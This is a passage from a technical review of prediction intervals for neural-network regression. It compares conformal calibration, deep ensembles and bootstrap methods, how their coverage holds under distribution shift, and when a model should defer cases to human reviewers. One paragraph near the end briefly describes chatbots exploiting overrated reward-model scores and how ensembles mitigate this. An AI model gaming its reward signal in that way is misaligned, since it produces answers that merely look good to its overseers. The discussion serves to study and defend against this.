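It also doesn't show how much the inputs helped. For the Tennessee pupils, a program that ignored the inputs and always reported the range from the 5% to the 95% point of the scores would have a width of 3.24. The calibrated ensemble's average width was 3.03, barely narrower. On data from a power plant, the width is 3.49 for the program that ignores the inputs and 0.73 for the ensemble.

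A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, had narrower calibrated intervals than every calibrated network on seven of the ten datasets. But its intervals had the same width for every case. A hospital that chose its method by coverage and average width could therefore choose one that can't rank children for deferral.

### Computing cost among conformal and bootstrap methods

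*Constructing Prediction Intervals with Neural Networks* (Contarino, Schubert Kabban and colleagues, 2022) tested 20 algorithms on 11 datasets at a nominal coverage of 95%. Ten of the datasets were tabular, and the eleventh contained rotated handwritten digits whose angle the network had to estimate. The study used ten random splits of each dataset, with 100 test cases in each split.

Their bootstrap methods use bagging to build ensembles of up to 1,000 networks, each trained on its own random sample. The main version, the pivot bootstrap, adds the variance across the networks to the variance of their errors on cases left out of their samples, and assumes a bell curve. Its noise estimate is the same for every case. The study did not include deep ensembles.

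Cross-conformal prediction splits the data as Khaki and Nettleton's cross-validation method does, here into 5, 10 or 20 parts. It calibrates on each part separately, rather than pooling the errors, and averages the results to decide which values belong in the interval. The table gives averages over the 11 datasets, calculated from Contarino and colleagues' figures. Relative width compares each method's interval width with that of the narrowest of all 20 methods on the same dataset.

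| Method | Networks trained | Average coverage | Average relative width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split conformal | 1 | 94.5% | 1.39 |
| Cross-conformal, 5 parts | 5 | 96.5% | 1.15 |
| Cross-conformal, 20 parts | 20 | 96.6% | 1.13 |
| Full conformal | 10,001 | 94.9% | 1.16 |
| Pivot bootstrap | 1,000 | 97.9% | 1.33 |

Using five networks instead of one removed most of the excess width of split conformal prediction, which had trained on only half of the available cases. Using 20 helped little more. Full conformal prediction needed 10,001 networks for 100 test cases, because it tried 100 possible values for each case, and its intervals were no narrower on average than those from five networks. Split conformal prediction's intervals were wider than those of the narrowest method by between 3% (on wine quality) and 134% (on yacht designs).

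Contarino and colleagues also ran each conformal method with a score based on a smooth curve fitted to the errors. This made intervals 5.8% narrower on average, but two of these versions covered only about 87% of cases on a dataset of song release years, so the narrowest method was not always a valid benchmark.

In a separate experiment, they varied the number of layers, the number of units per layer and the activation function, which is the formula each unit applies to its input. Split conformal coverage stayed close to 95% for all 54 designs they tried on the tabular data, while pivot bootstrap coverage depended on the design. Better-fitting networks generally had narrower intervals, but the network with the smallest prediction error did not produce the narrowest intervals with adequate coverage on any of the 11 datasets. A hospital that needs good intervals should therefore compare networks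 on their intervals as well as their errors.

Contarino and colleagues checked coverage within groups on two datasets. For Boston neighbourhoods beside the Charles River, where homes cost more, the pivot bootstrap's intervals covered 95% of prices. Split and cross-conformal intervals covered less, one 79% and the other 86%, but the paper's text and table differ on which is which. Only 81 of the 1,000 test results came from these riverside neighbourhoods, and some neighbourhoods must have been tested more than once, because the dataset has only 506.

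The other dataset concerns the heating needs of buildings. For buildings with a predicted load between 20 and 30 units, split conformal coverage was 81%, compared with 94% for cross-conformal prediction with 20 parts and 99% for the bootstrap. Most of the misses occurred because the network predicted loads that were too high in that range. The bootstrap's intervals were wide enough to allow for such errors, although their extra width looks wasteful in the overall average.

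### Calibrating during or after training

A developer could also try to train a network to give calibrated intervals without a separate calibration step. Dheur tested this on 57 tabular datasets with two kinds of network, one that predicts a mixture of three bell curves and one that predicts 64 quantiles. Dheur measured the average gap between stated and observed frequencies over many quantile levels, rather than at a single nominal level. For example, if 85% of outcomes fell below the predicted 90% quantiles, the gap at that level would be 5 percentage points.

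Without correction, the networks were miscalibrated by more than chance would explain on many of the datasets. Dheur then compared regularisation, which adds a penalty for miscalibration to the training loss, with recalibration, which adjusts the predictions after training. For example, if only 90% of outcomes in the calibration set fall below the predicted 95% points, recalibration uses a higher predicted percentile, chosen so that 95% of those outcomes fall below it. For quantile networks, recalibration was a version of CQR.

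Adjusting predictions after training gave significantly better calibration than any of the penalties. To make the comparison fair, Dheur also trained the regularised networks on the calibration cases. The link between recalibration and conformal prediction helps to explain the result, and the link becomes exact if the observed frequencies are computed with n + 1 instead of n as the divisor.

Recalibration gave the mixture networks better calibration than a penalty did, but generally a worse continuous ranked probability score. This score is equivalent to the pinball loss averaged over all quantile levels, so it rewards both calibration and narrow predictions. Part of the difference in score follows from the set-up, because Dheur chose the strength of each penalty so that it could worsen the score by no more than 10% on validation data. For quantile networks, CQR beat the penalties on both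 calibration and this score. Using a penalty and recalibration together did not improve calibration further and made the predictions less accurate.

### Errors that one test set hides

All these studies rely mainly on average coverage over test cases. Sluijterman criticises this practice in a thesis chapter based on *How to Evaluate Uncertainty Estimates in Machine Learning for Regression?* (2021).

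An interval depends on the training data, so testing a single trained model can't show how well the method works in general. Sluijterman fitted a straight line to 25 simulated points, built an 80% interval with a textbook formula that is exact for such data, and measured its coverage on 500 test points. Over 500 repetitions with new data, coverage ranged from 58% to 92%. Random variation in the 500 test points would give a standard deviation of only about 1.8 percentage points, so most of the variation came from the small training sets. That variation would be much smaller for a model trained on 12,000 radiographs.

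Repeated random splits help only partly, because they reuse the same cases. The smallest dataset used by Dewolf and colleagues has 135 cases, which leaves 27 for testing. Coverage on this dataset typically varied by about 8 percentage points from one split to the next, even after calibration.

Average coverage also hides errors that cancel between regions, as in the earlier examples of easy and difficult children. In one of Sluijterman's examples, a model wrongly assumes that the noise is the same everywhere, yet its 68% intervals cover 65% of outcomes overall, so the test shows almost nothing wrong. Developers can also adjust a method's noise setting until coverage on held-out cases looks right, and good coverage on a similar test set is then to be expected.

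Errors can cancel within a single interval too. For example, an inflated noise estimate can make up for a bias that all the networks share. Good coverage of the total interval is therefore no evidence that the disagreement among the networks is accurate.

Many papers instead compare methods by log-likelihood, the average logarithm of the probability density the model gave to the true values. The original deep-ensemble paper used it to compare ensembles with dropout. But log-likelihood also improves when point predictions are more accurate. Sluijterman constructed two methods with almost identical scores, −3.109 and −3.110. The slightly better one had the more accurate mean, but its 68% intervals covered only 57% of outcomes, against 67% for the other. Deep ensembles had smaller point errors than dropout as well as better log-likelihoods, so those results don't show whether their uncertainty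 estimates were better.

### Testing on simulated data

Sluijterman's answer is to simulate the data, so that the tester knows the true function f(x) and the noise σ(x) at every input. The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a distribution from which to draw inputs and outcomes.
2. Draw one set of test inputs and keep it fixed for all methods.
3. Draw a new training set, train the model and compute an interval for every test input. Repeat this 100 times.
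4. For each test input, average the coverage over the 100 intervals.
5. Average the squared difference between that coverage and the nominal level over all test inputs.

If the noise follows a bell curve, the coverage of an interval from L to U can be computed exactly, without drawing any test outcomes:

Φ((U − f(x))/σ(x)) − Φ((L − f(x))/σ(x))

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Suppose a girl's expected reading is 120 months and the noise has a standard deviation of 8.5 months. One training run gives the interval [106, 134], with 90% coverage, and another gives [112, 140], with 82%. Her average coverage over the two runs is 86%.

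The score in the last step is zero only if coverage is right for every input, so too much coverage in one region no longer cancels too little in another. The earlier constant-width intervals covered 96% of the easy children, who make up nine in ten, and 39% of the difficult ones. They would score 0.9 × 0.06² + 0.1 × 0.51² = 0.029, while intervals with 90% coverage in both groups would score zero.

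The simulation also lets us check the model's uncertainty about f(x) separately from the noise. Sluijterman did this for a bootstrap ensemble of 50 networks and a version of dropout, on a simple curve with constant noise. In all 100 simulations, both methods' prediction intervals had close to nominal coverage. Their confidence intervals for the curve were much less reliable, and the bootstrap's were often too wide.

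Sluijterman ran similar tests on a variant of deep ensembles and found extremely poor coverage in some regions. The networks' predictions were biased there, and the intervals were centred on them. The intervals also did not always widen enough where training data were sparse, especially in gaps between observed inputs.

The results depend on how realistic the simulation is. Simulating normally distributed noise, for instance, would favour mean-variance networks. A tester can model the simulation on a real dataset, as Sluijterman did with Boston house prices, or divide a very large dataset into one test set and 100 training sets. The second option avoids simulated data, but it can test only prediction intervals, because nobody knows the true function.

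### Coverage, width and cost for each family

Quantile networks need only one training run and handled extreme outcomes best, but their uncalibrated coverage was too uneven to rely on. Neither Dewolf and colleagues nor Dheur tested QD or IPIV, so their results may not hold for interval-output networks trained on coverage and width.

Deep ensembles need about five times the computation of a single network, and their intervals were usually wider than necessary. They are a serious alternative to split conformal prediction when labelled cases are scarce, because every member trains on all of the cases and none are held back for calibration. The evidence for this comes mainly from Dewolf and colleagues, who used small networks and one method of building ensembles.

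Conformal calibration corrected average coverage for nearly every model, and the split version needs no extra training run. Its main drawback is that some labelled data must be set aside for calibration. A developer with few cases can lose less data this way by using five-part cross-conformal prediction, which takes as many training runs as an ensemble of five. With thousands of cases, a hospital could conformalize an ensemble without widening its intervals much, but it would still have to check coverage separately for each group of patients.

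## Comparisons under distribution shift

To find out how intervals perform in new conditions, researchers train and calibrate on data from one set of conditions and test on data from another.

### Calibrated networks on unfamiliar images

Gustafsson and colleagues made such a comparison in 2023 for networks that estimate a number from an image. They built eight datasets from public sources, with 6,592 to 20,614 training images each. The tasks included estimating the volume of a heart chamber from an ultrasound image and the size of a skin lesion from a photograph. For each of the two datasets of computer-generated images, they also made two versions with a deliberate shift, bringing the total to twelve.

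All the methods used the same network design. After training, Gustafsson and colleagues used held-out images from the training conditions to apply the CQR correction to every method's intervals, so that each method started with 90% coverage on those images. This turned the quantile network into CQR and the deep ensemble into a conformalized ensemble. The table gives coverage on the test images for three of the methods.

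| Task | Change from training to test | Constant width | CQR | Deep ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting cells (generated) | None | 91% | 90% | 90% |
| Counting cells (generated) | From 51–150 cells to 1–200 | 55% | 52% | 59% |
| Brain tumour size | Other scans, chosen at random | 89% | 88% | 87% |
| Wealth from satellite images | Other African countries | 87% | 82% | 87% |
| Heart chamber volume | From contracted to relaxed hearts | 60% | 71% | 80% |
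| Skin lesion size | From Austria to Australia | 71% | 72% | 82% |
| Area of cell nuclei | Other hospitals | 84% | 68% | 55% |
| Area of buildings | From US cities to rural Austria | 64% | 76% | 81% |

Without shift, every method's coverage stayed close to 90%, but none reached 90% on the six real datasets. Averaged over those datasets, coverage was 76% for constant-width intervals, 76% for CQR and 79% for the deep ensemble, so the choice of method mattered much less than the dataset. The ensemble did best on hearts, skin lesions and buildings, but on cell nuclei it covered only 55%, while constant-width intervals covered 84%. Gustafsson and colleagues could not explain this reversal.

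In the cell-counting test with shift, about half the images had counts outside the training range. If coverage stayed at 90% for the other half, constant-width intervals must have covered only about 20% of the images outside the range. Coverage also fell at each step as the test range widened.

The benchmark reports interval widths only for images from the training conditions, so we don't know how much the ensemble's intervals widened on unfamiliar images, or whether they were still narrow enough to use.

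### Rejecting unfamiliar images

If a system could recognise unfamiliar images and pass them to a person, poor coverage on those images would matter less. The best of several methods that Gustafsson and colleagues tested for this used the 512 numbers that the network computes just before its final layers. They fitted a mixture of four Gaussian distributions to these numbers for the training images, then used it to calculate a density for each new image. The system rejected an image if its density was lower than that of 95% of the held-out images from the training conditions, so it would reject about 5% of familiar images.

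The next table shows the effect on a single mean-variance network.

| Task | Acceptance rate | Coverage before rejection | Coverage of accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting cells, with shift | 54% | 54% | 89% |
| Heart chamber volume | 71% | 73% | 75% |
| Skin lesion size | 85% | 80% | 82% |
| Area of cell nuclei | 91% | 59% | 60% |
| Area of buildings | 65% | 70% | 77% |

On the generated images, rejection removed almost exactly the cases outside the training range and restored coverage, but it barely helped on the real images. On the heart images, people would have had to handle 29% of the cases, and the intervals for the rest would still have missed the true value one time in four. Gustafsson and colleagues suggest that real images may need a better model of what is familiar, but they leave the question open. Good results on artificial data may not carry over to real data, because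 the artificial shift is often clear-cut enough for a simple detector to find.

Member disagreement was a worse signal. Rejecting the hearts on which the deep ensemble's members disagreed most lowered coverage of the remaining hearts from 80% to 76%, which implies that the intervals had covered about 87% of the rejected hearts. Disagreement is part of the interval's width, so the rejected hearts had wider intervals, and wider intervals more often contain the true value, as Rubi and Katz also found. The rejected hearts may still have had larger point errors, in which case a cardiologist would have been right to look at them.

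### Three grades of shift in engineering data

Lawal and colleagues published a broader comparison in October 2026, covering 12 methods and seven engineering datasets. Each dataset has a variable for which an engineer might use a model outside the range of its training data. For a power plant, this variable is the outdoor temperature, and the model has to predict the plant's output during a heatwave. They set the nominal level at 95%, repeated every test five times and used three levels of shift.

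1. **No shift.** Training and test cases come from a random split of the same data.
2. **Mild shift.** Both sets span the whole range of the variable, but the test cases are concentrated at one end, so hot days are rare in training and common in the test.
3. **Severe shift.** The training data stop at a threshold and all test cases lie beyond it. The power-plant model learns from the coolest 75% of hours and has to predict the hottest 25%.

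Five datasets have this kind of severe shift, so they test extrapolation. Four of them cover concrete older than 28 days, buildings with more glass than any in training, and yachts and naval ships at higher speeds than in training. In the remaining two datasets, the inputs largely overlap with the training inputs, but their relation to the target changes. One covers jet engines that develop a kind of fault absent from the training data, and the other covers a cheap air-quality sensor that was set up before December and used through the winter.

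The table shows average coverage for five of the methods. The last column gives the average width under severe shift as a share of the full range of outcomes.

| Method | No shift | Mild shift | Mild shift, worst group | Severe shift | Width, severe shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 96% | 91% | 81% | 60% | 0.41 |
| Quantile network | 90% | 85% | 77% | 46% | 0.27 |
| Split conformal | 96% | 89% | 79% | 48% | 0.22 |
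| CQR | 96% | 91% | 83% | 56% | 0.31 |
| Weighted CQR, answered cases only | 96% | 95% | 91% | 88% | 0.36 |

These rows do not compare the three families fairly. Split conformal prediction and both versions of CQR used decision trees as the base model, and a further conformal method used a Gaussian process. The gap between 60% and 48% under severe shift could therefore be due as much to the difference between networks and trees as to that between ensembles and conformal prediction. Gustafsson and colleagues gave every method the same network and the same calibration, so their benchmark compares the families better. In it, ensembles did best overall on the real images, though constant-width intervals did better on cell nuclei.

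Under severe shift, no method had the best interval score on more than two of the seven engineering datasets, and a statistical test found no systematic difference between the methods' ranks (p = 0.63). With so few datasets, the test could easily have missed a real difference.

The kind of shift made a larger difference. Across the 11 methods that always return an interval, average coverage was 46% on the five extrapolation datasets and 81% on the two where the relation changed. Coverage fell most where the point predictions worsened most. Typical errors grew by a factor of 1.4 for the power plant and the jet engines, about 6 for the buildings and 70 for the yachts. Across all combinations of method and dataset, the rank correlation between growth in error and loss of coverage was 0.74, and Gustafsson and colleagues saw a similar pattern in their images. A hospital that starts using a model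 on new patients could therefore get an early warning by comparing the model's predictions with a few dozen readings by radiologists. If the errors are clearly larger than in the original validation, the intervals are probably too narrow as well.

Accurate predictions did not guarantee good intervals, though. Split conformal prediction had the smallest point errors under severe shift, but its intervals covered only 48% of the true values because they kept the width that suited the training conditions. The deep ensemble's point errors were about twice as large, but its intervals covered 60% because they were much wider.

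The air-quality dataset is the only one of the seven that follows a device in the field over time. The sensor stood on an Italian road beside a reference instrument, which supplied the true carbon monoxide level for most hours. In one run, the deep ensemble and CQR both covered 93% to 97% of held-out hours from before December. From December to March, monthly coverage was 77% to 84% for the ensemble and 86% to 93% for CQR. Coverage fell with the change of season and did not recover, and a test on the autumn months would not have revealed the drop.

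The benchmark has limits besides the choice of base models. Each dataset has a single shift variable with a single threshold, and the training sets have at most 3,000 cases. Three of the datasets come from simulators and one from a towing tank. The results are therefore stronger evidence of how intervals can fail than of how often they will fail in practice.

### New groups and new sources

Under mild shift, coverage looks tolerable on average but not in the worst group. The deep ensemble covered 91% of cases overall and 81% in its worst group. Nearly all the methods had a gap of 5 to 10 percentage points between the two figures. In three of the datasets, the groups are bands of the shift variable, so the loss of coverage tended to fall on the cases least like the training data.

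Part of any such gap is chance, because the lowest of several small groups will usually be below the average even if all have the same long-run coverage. But chance is unlikely to explain all of it, because the conformal method built on a Gaussian process was tested on the same cases and its coverage fell only from 94% to 90%. That method's intervals widen with distance from the training data.

A test that holds out whole groups shows larger losses. *SteelAgent* (Volkov, Sultimov and colleagues, 2026) studied models that predict the tensile strength of steel from its composition and heat treatment, using CQR with decision trees to produce nominal 90% intervals. The comparisons differed only in what was held out and, to some extent, in the number of records.

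| Held out for testing | Coverage | Average width (megapascals) |
|---|---|---|
| Random records | 91.0% | 378 |
| Whole grades of steel | 83.1% | 357 |
| Whole families of steel | 76.1% | 385 |
| Whole sources of data | 37.6% | 412 |

When the test steels came from a source the model had never seen, the intervals were only 9% wider than in the random split, but the typical error of a companion model that made only point predictions was 2.4 times as large. An engineer looking only at the widths would have had almost no sign that anything was wrong.

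The study doesn't show what caused the drop. A new source may contain different alloys, and its laboratory may also have measured strength differently. Volkov and colleagues reanalysed published tables and did not have the individual predictions, so they could not check which steels had strengths outside the predicted intervals.

They also ran a simulation with twelve groups of data, in which they knew how the outcomes were generated. When they held out two groups at random, coverage averaged 54%, with a standard deviation of 28.5 percentage points over 20 repetitions. Coverage was therefore good for some held-out groups and very low for others. For a bone-age model, a held-out group would correspond to another hospital, so a successful trial at one new hospital would be weak evidence about the next. A shift need not reduce coverage, however. Volkov and colleagues point out that a model that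 is always wrong by exactly one unit keeps its coverage however the inputs change.

Grouped records can distort calibration even when the conditions stay the same. The jet-engine data contain many records from each engine, and the model predicts how many flights the engine has left. Lawal and colleagues normally put whole engines into the calibration set. When they drew calibration records at random instead, some came from engines the model had trained on, and its errors on those records were too small.

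The coverage of split conformal prediction fell on new engines from 96% to 90% overall, and from 90% to 78% in the worst band of remaining life. Its intervals also became a quarter narrower, which made them look better. The coverage of CQR fell less, from 95% to 93%. A hospital whose archive holds several radiographs of the same child should therefore keep all of that child's images on the same side of the split.

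### Outside the range of the training data

No method that learns only from the training data can guarantee coverage outside the range of that data. Each method's behavior there depends on the form of its base model.

A decision tree divides the inputs with a series of thresholds and gives the same answer for everything beyond the last one. In the building data, heating demand rises with the share of glass. The trees were trained on buildings with up to 25% glass. At 40% glass they predicted an average demand of 22.8 units, the same as at 25%, while the true average was 25.4. The interval bounds also stayed the same, and every tree-based method's intervals contained the true demand for between 2% and 4% of the buildings with 40% glass. The intervals contained none of the true values for yachts above the training speeds, where the water's resistance rises steeply.

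Conformal calibration could not correct this, because it widens a band by an amount learned from data where the band was in the right place, and here the whole band was misplaced. A tree-based model trained on no one older than 16 would likewise tend to give a 19-year-old the same interval as a 16-year-old.

Ordinary neural networks continue their last trend in a straight line. The deep ensemble predicted 24.5 units at 40% glass, much closer to the truth, and had the best interval score on that dataset. But a straight line is only sometimes right, and across all seven datasets the ensemble and the quantile network had the largest point errors under severe shift.

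Far from the data, a Gaussian process's prediction moves towards an average value and its interval widens. The speed of both changes depends on the kernel, a formula for how similar the outcomes of two cases should be, given the distance between their inputs. With the default kernel, the intervals contained the true outcome in every naval test case, but they were twice as wide as the whole range of outcomes, which is too wide to be useful to the engineer.

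Lawal and colleagues then chose each method's settings by its interval score on held-out cases from the training conditions, as a developer would before deployment. This gave the Gaussian process a different kernel, and its coverage fell from 100% to 80% on the naval data and rose from 8% to 48% on the buildings data. A developer would have had no reason to expect either change from the held-out cases, because kernels that fit equally well inside the training range can behave quite differently outside it.

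The same held for tuning in general. The rank correlation between improvement on the held-out cases and improvement on the test cases was 0.33 without shift, 0.40 under mild shift and 0.04 under severe shift. Tuned settings beat the defaults in 59%, 58% and 49% of runs, respectively, so tuning was no better than chance under severe shift.

### Whether a rescaled ensemble survives a shift

Multiplying the widths of the ensemble's intervals by a constant might correct them under severe shift, because the widths still tracked the size of the errors, with a rank correlation of 0.65. This would not work for the tree-based quantile methods, whose widths had a rank correlation with error of only about 0.2.

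*Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates*, published by NVIDIA in August 2026, tests whether a multiplier fitted in the training conditions still works in new ones. Its networks replace slow simulations of the airflow around a car by predicting the pressure and three components of friction at each point of the car's surface. NVIDIA's researchers trained an ensemble of five networks on fastbacks, whose roofs slope down to the tail, and tested it on fastbacks, notchbacks and estate cars. The networks did not output variances, so the intervals reflected only the disagreement between the networks' predictions.

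As expected, the uncorrected intervals were too narrow, with 66% to 68% coverage at a nominal 95% on all three body styles. The researchers then used 100 other fastbacks to fit one multiplier for each of the four predicted quantities, with values between 2.6 and 3.4. With these multipliers, coverage was 95.4% on fastbacks and 94.7% on both notchbacks and estate cars, so the correction carried over to unfamiliar shapes here.

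That is encouraging, but the test was easy. On estate cars the ensemble's pressure errors were 35% larger than on fastbacks, while its disagreement about pressure was only 11% larger. Errors in the friction components grew much less, and the coverage figure averages over all four quantities, so coverage for pressure alone may be too low. A multiplier enlarges the intervals for every car by the same factor, so it can't correct for disagreement that grows more slowly than the errors.

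The researchers also tried a sharper extrapolation, with aircraft wing sections at angles up to about 2.5 degrees outside the training range. They tested a Gaussian process and a version of dropout there, but not an ensemble. After calibration inside the range, the errors should have been about as large as the stated standard deviations. Outside it, they were 4.7 times as large for the Gaussian process and 2.0 times as large for dropout. If an ensemble behaves similarly, its multiplier would be too small outside the training range, where the engineer most needs it, though nobody seems to have measured this directly.

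The car experiment also shows how well ensemble disagreement can identify cases to hand over. The ensemble disagreed more about a randomly chosen estate car than a randomly chosen fastback 88% of the time. It disagreed more about a notchback than a fastback only 56% of the time, which is close to chance. Sending the cars with the most disagreement back to the simulator modestly lowered the average pressure error on the remaining cars.

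### Errors that the members share

On the car data, the five networks probably share much of their error in predicting drag, and disagreement between them can't reveal shared error. Drag is the quantity engineers mostly want, and they compute it by adding up pressure and friction over the car's whole surface. Averaging the networks should cancel the errors that differ between them, but the ensemble's drag error was 5.7% for fastbacks and 9.9% for estate cars, compared with 4.4% and 9.7% for its first member alone. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* reports no consistent relation between the stated uncertainty about drag and the actual error, and notes that no uncertainty score can rank cases by a bias they share.

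Graph networks, which are neural networks for linked data, show the problem more clearly. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* includes a test on a Californian road network, where a model estimates the traffic speed at some points from measurements at others. The deep ensemble's estimates were more accurate than those of a baseline that gave every point the same bell curve, with a typical error of 13.6 against 16.4. Yet the ensemble had the worse log-likelihood, with a loss of 2.39 against 1.37, and a single network did about as badly, with a loss of 2.51. Since the ensemble's means were better than the baseline's, its variances must be at fault. They were low almost everywhere, including far from the measured points.

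The same work then tested distribution shift on two larger datasets by training on points with loosely connected neighbours and testing on points in dense clusters. On the regression dataset, the share of variation that the ensemble explained fell from 60% to 36%. The ensemble gave the true values less than 3% more likelihood than a single network did, whereas earlier studies of image models had found gains of around 20%. One would hope for a clearer advantage under such a shift, and for more disagreement among the ensemble's networks. The tests did not measure interval coverage.

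The explanation lies in how graph networks compute. Each point repeatedly combines its own information with that of its neighbours, so predictions change little from one point to the next. The members also agree wherever they have to fit a measured value. If they agree at the measured points and vary smoothly in between, they have little room to differ. For members that fit the measured values exactly, the work proves that

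total disagreement ≤ (ρ − E) / λ

Here ρ is the average roughness of the members' predictions, where roughness is the sum, over all links, of the squared difference between the predictions at the two ends. E is the least roughness that any set of predictions could have while fitting the measured values, and λ is small if some points are poorly connected to measured ones.

Suppose a single unmeasured point lies between two neighbours that both have a speed of 50. A prediction of 50 would have no roughness, so E is 0, and λ is 2 because the point has two links. If half the members predict 47 and half predict 53, each has a roughness of 9 + 9 = 18, and the bound is 18/2 = 9, which equals the variance of their predictions. Members with smoother predictions would have to agree more closely, even if the true speed at that point was far from 50.

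Inputs chosen by optimisation are an even harder test, because the search tends to select inputs on which the model is wrong. Chatbot developers often train a reward model, a network that predicts how highly people would rate an answer, and then train the chatbot to produce answers with high predicted ratings. Some of those answers will score well only because the reward model overrates them. An ensemble of reward models helps if its members overrate different answers, since the developer can then use the lowest of their scores or subtract a penalty for disagreement. Coste, Anwar and colleagues found in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) that such cautious scoring almost eliminated the problem when a system picked the best of many candidate answers. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues found that ensembles beat single reward models,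 and did better when the members had separate pretraining, the long first stage of a language model's training. But some bad answers still earned high scores, because all the members made the same mistake. The 2026 results on cars and graphs suggest a similar risk for an engineer who searches thousands of designs for the one with the lowest predicted drag. The winner may be a design whose drag all five networks underestimate, and if they also agree closely, the engineer could not detect the error from their disagreement.

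### Abstaining for lack of comparable cases

Weighted CQR had the best coverage under severe shift in the engineering benchmark because it rarely gave a finite interval, and Lawal and colleagues counted infinite intervals as abstentions. The next table shows the results for each dataset.

| Dataset | Share of cases answered | Coverage of answered cases |
|---|---|---|
| Jet engines, new fault | 63% | 97% |
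| Air-quality sensor in winter | 32% | 95% |
| Power plant in hot weather | 5% | 93% |
| Older concrete | 3% | 67% |
| Buildings, yachts, naval ships | 0% | – |

On the five extrapolation datasets, it abstained on 98% of cases on average, which is the right response when the calibration data contain nothing comparable. But when it did answer, the interval could still be wrong. For older concrete, it answered about eight cases per run, and a third of those intervals missed the true value.

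The good coverage on jet engines and the air sensor was partly luck. In both cases, the relation between inputs and outcomes had changed, which the weights can't detect, so the theory doesn't guarantee equally good coverage for the next fault or the next winter.

Under mild shift, where the theory does apply, weighted CQR worked as intended, but it abstained often when the effective sample size was small. On the six datasets for which the exact weights are known, ordinary CQR with the same trees covered 91% of cases overall and 83% in the worst group. Weighted CQR covered 95% and 92% of the cases it answered. It abstained on at most 1% of cases in the four datasets where the effective sample size was above 120. The abstention rate was 26% at an effective size of 38, 54% at 12 and 76% at 7. In the smallest dataset, it abstained on 31% of cases even without shift.

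A shortage of comparable calibration cases caused these abstentions, not poor estimates of the weights. When Lawal and colleagues substituted the exact weights, the method abstained on 28% of cases instead of 26%, with about the same coverage. A hospital could reduce such abstentions by having radiologists read more images of the kinds of patient it now sees, but a better classifier for estimating the weights would help little.

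The method also needs a batch of new inputs, because it estimates the weights by comparing new inputs with old ones. A new clinic with a different mix of patients would have no such batch when its first child arrived. Radiologists would have to read every radiograph until the clinic had collected enough of them for the software to select which ones to defer.

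## Experiments on when a model should abstain

Weighted conformal prediction abstains, by returning an infinite interval, when too few calibration cases are comparable to the new one. Most intervals are finite, so a hospital needs another rule to decide which of the remaining radiographs to defer to a human.

### The cost of answering and the cost of deferring

Suppose the hospital judges every estimate by its squared error, in square months. If the software answers, the expected loss is the model's expected squared error on that case. If a radiologist reads the image instead, the expected loss is the radiologist's own expected squared error plus the cost of the reading, expressed in the same units. The software should therefore defer when

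model's expected squared error > reviewer's expected squared error + cost of review

The left side is the variance of the outcome around its true mean for such cases plus the squared distance between that mean and the estimate. An ensemble's combined variance estimates this total. For the girl with an estimate of 120 months, it was 73.2. Suppose that a radiologist's errors have a standard deviation of 6 months, which gives a variance of 36, and that the hospital would accept 20 square months of extra error to save one reading. The expected loss from deferring is then 36 + 20 = 56. Since 73.2 is larger, the software should defer, which lowers the expected loss by 17.2. If the ensemble's variance were understated by half, at 36.6, the software would wrongly keep the case.

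The hospital must measure the model's error and the radiologists' error against the same kind of reference, so that noise in the reference adds the same amount to both and cancels out when they are compared. If the model learned its variance from single readings, but the hospital checked its radiologists against the average of six readings, the noise would mainly inflate the model's estimated error. The software would then defer too many children's cases to the radiologists.

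With a fixed review budget, the model only needs to rank cases correctly by variance. *Model Agnostic Explainable Selective Regression via Uncertainty Estimation* (2023) cites a proof that, under squared error and with a fixed acceptance rate, the best rule is to answer the cases with the lowest variance. A model that reports half the true variance for every child therefore still sends the radiologists the right cases. With the cost threshold of 56, however, it would defer only children whose true variance exceeds 112, and would wrongly fail to defer those whose true variance is between 56 and 112.

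The proof assumes the best possible predictor, whose only error comes from noise in the outcome. A real network can also be biased for some group of children, in which case a ranking by variance may be wrong too.

The predicted variance is uncertain, and near the threshold a small error can reverse the decision on whether to abstain. *Selective Nonparametric Regression via Testing* (2023) replaces the direct comparison of predicted variance and threshold with a statistical test of the variance at the new input, and reports that the test does better in both theory and experiments. A hospital could use such a test cautiously by letting the software answer only when there is good evidence that the variance is below 56.

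### Coverage among the cases the model keeps

The conformal guarantee applies to average coverage over all new patients, so it may not hold for those who remain after deferral. Suppose 1,000 children have nominal 90% intervals, and the 500 narrowest intervals cover 84% of true values while the 500 widest cover 96%, for an average of 90%. If the hospital defers the children with the 500 widest intervals, the number of wrong intervals in use falls from 100 to 80, but coverage also falls, to 84%. A doctor who trusts the stated 90% will expect 10% of the remaining intervals to miss the true value, when 16% do.

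*Conformalized Large-Scale Selective Inference with Informative and Trustworthy Prediction Sets* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows the same effect in a batch of 30 images, where a classifier gives each image a set of possible labels. Three of the 30 sets missed the true label. Nine others listed every possible label, so they could not miss the true one but gave no information. Dropping those nine raised the share of misses from 10% to 14.3% (3 of 21).

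The loss of coverage can be much larger. In *Selective Conformal Inference with False Coverage-statement Rate Control* (Bao, Huo and colleagues, 2024), ordinary conformal intervals with a nominal coverage of 90% covered only 61.5% of the prices in a subset of houses selected for prediction.

Deferral can also raise coverage. In the earlier example, constant intervals of ±10 months covered 96% of the easy children and 39% of the difficult ones. If the hospital could recognise the difficult children and defer them all, coverage on the rest would be 96%, and their intervals would be wider than a 90% level requires.

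### Calibrating on the accepted cases

Bao and colleagues correct coverage by applying the same selection to the calibration set:

1. Train the model and choose a rule for accepting cases, such as "accept every radiograph whose uncalibrated band is at most 30 months wide".
2. Apply the rule to the calibration set and keep the m cases that pass.
3. Run the usual split procedure on those m cases alone, and use the resulting q for new cases that pass the rule.

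If 499 of 999 calibration cases pass, a 90% interval uses the 450th smallest of the 499 errors. In the example with 1,000 children, the narrow intervals would have to be about 17% wider to raise coverage from 84% to 90%, assuming the errors follow a bell curve. On the house prices, the method raised coverage from 61.5% to 91.4%.

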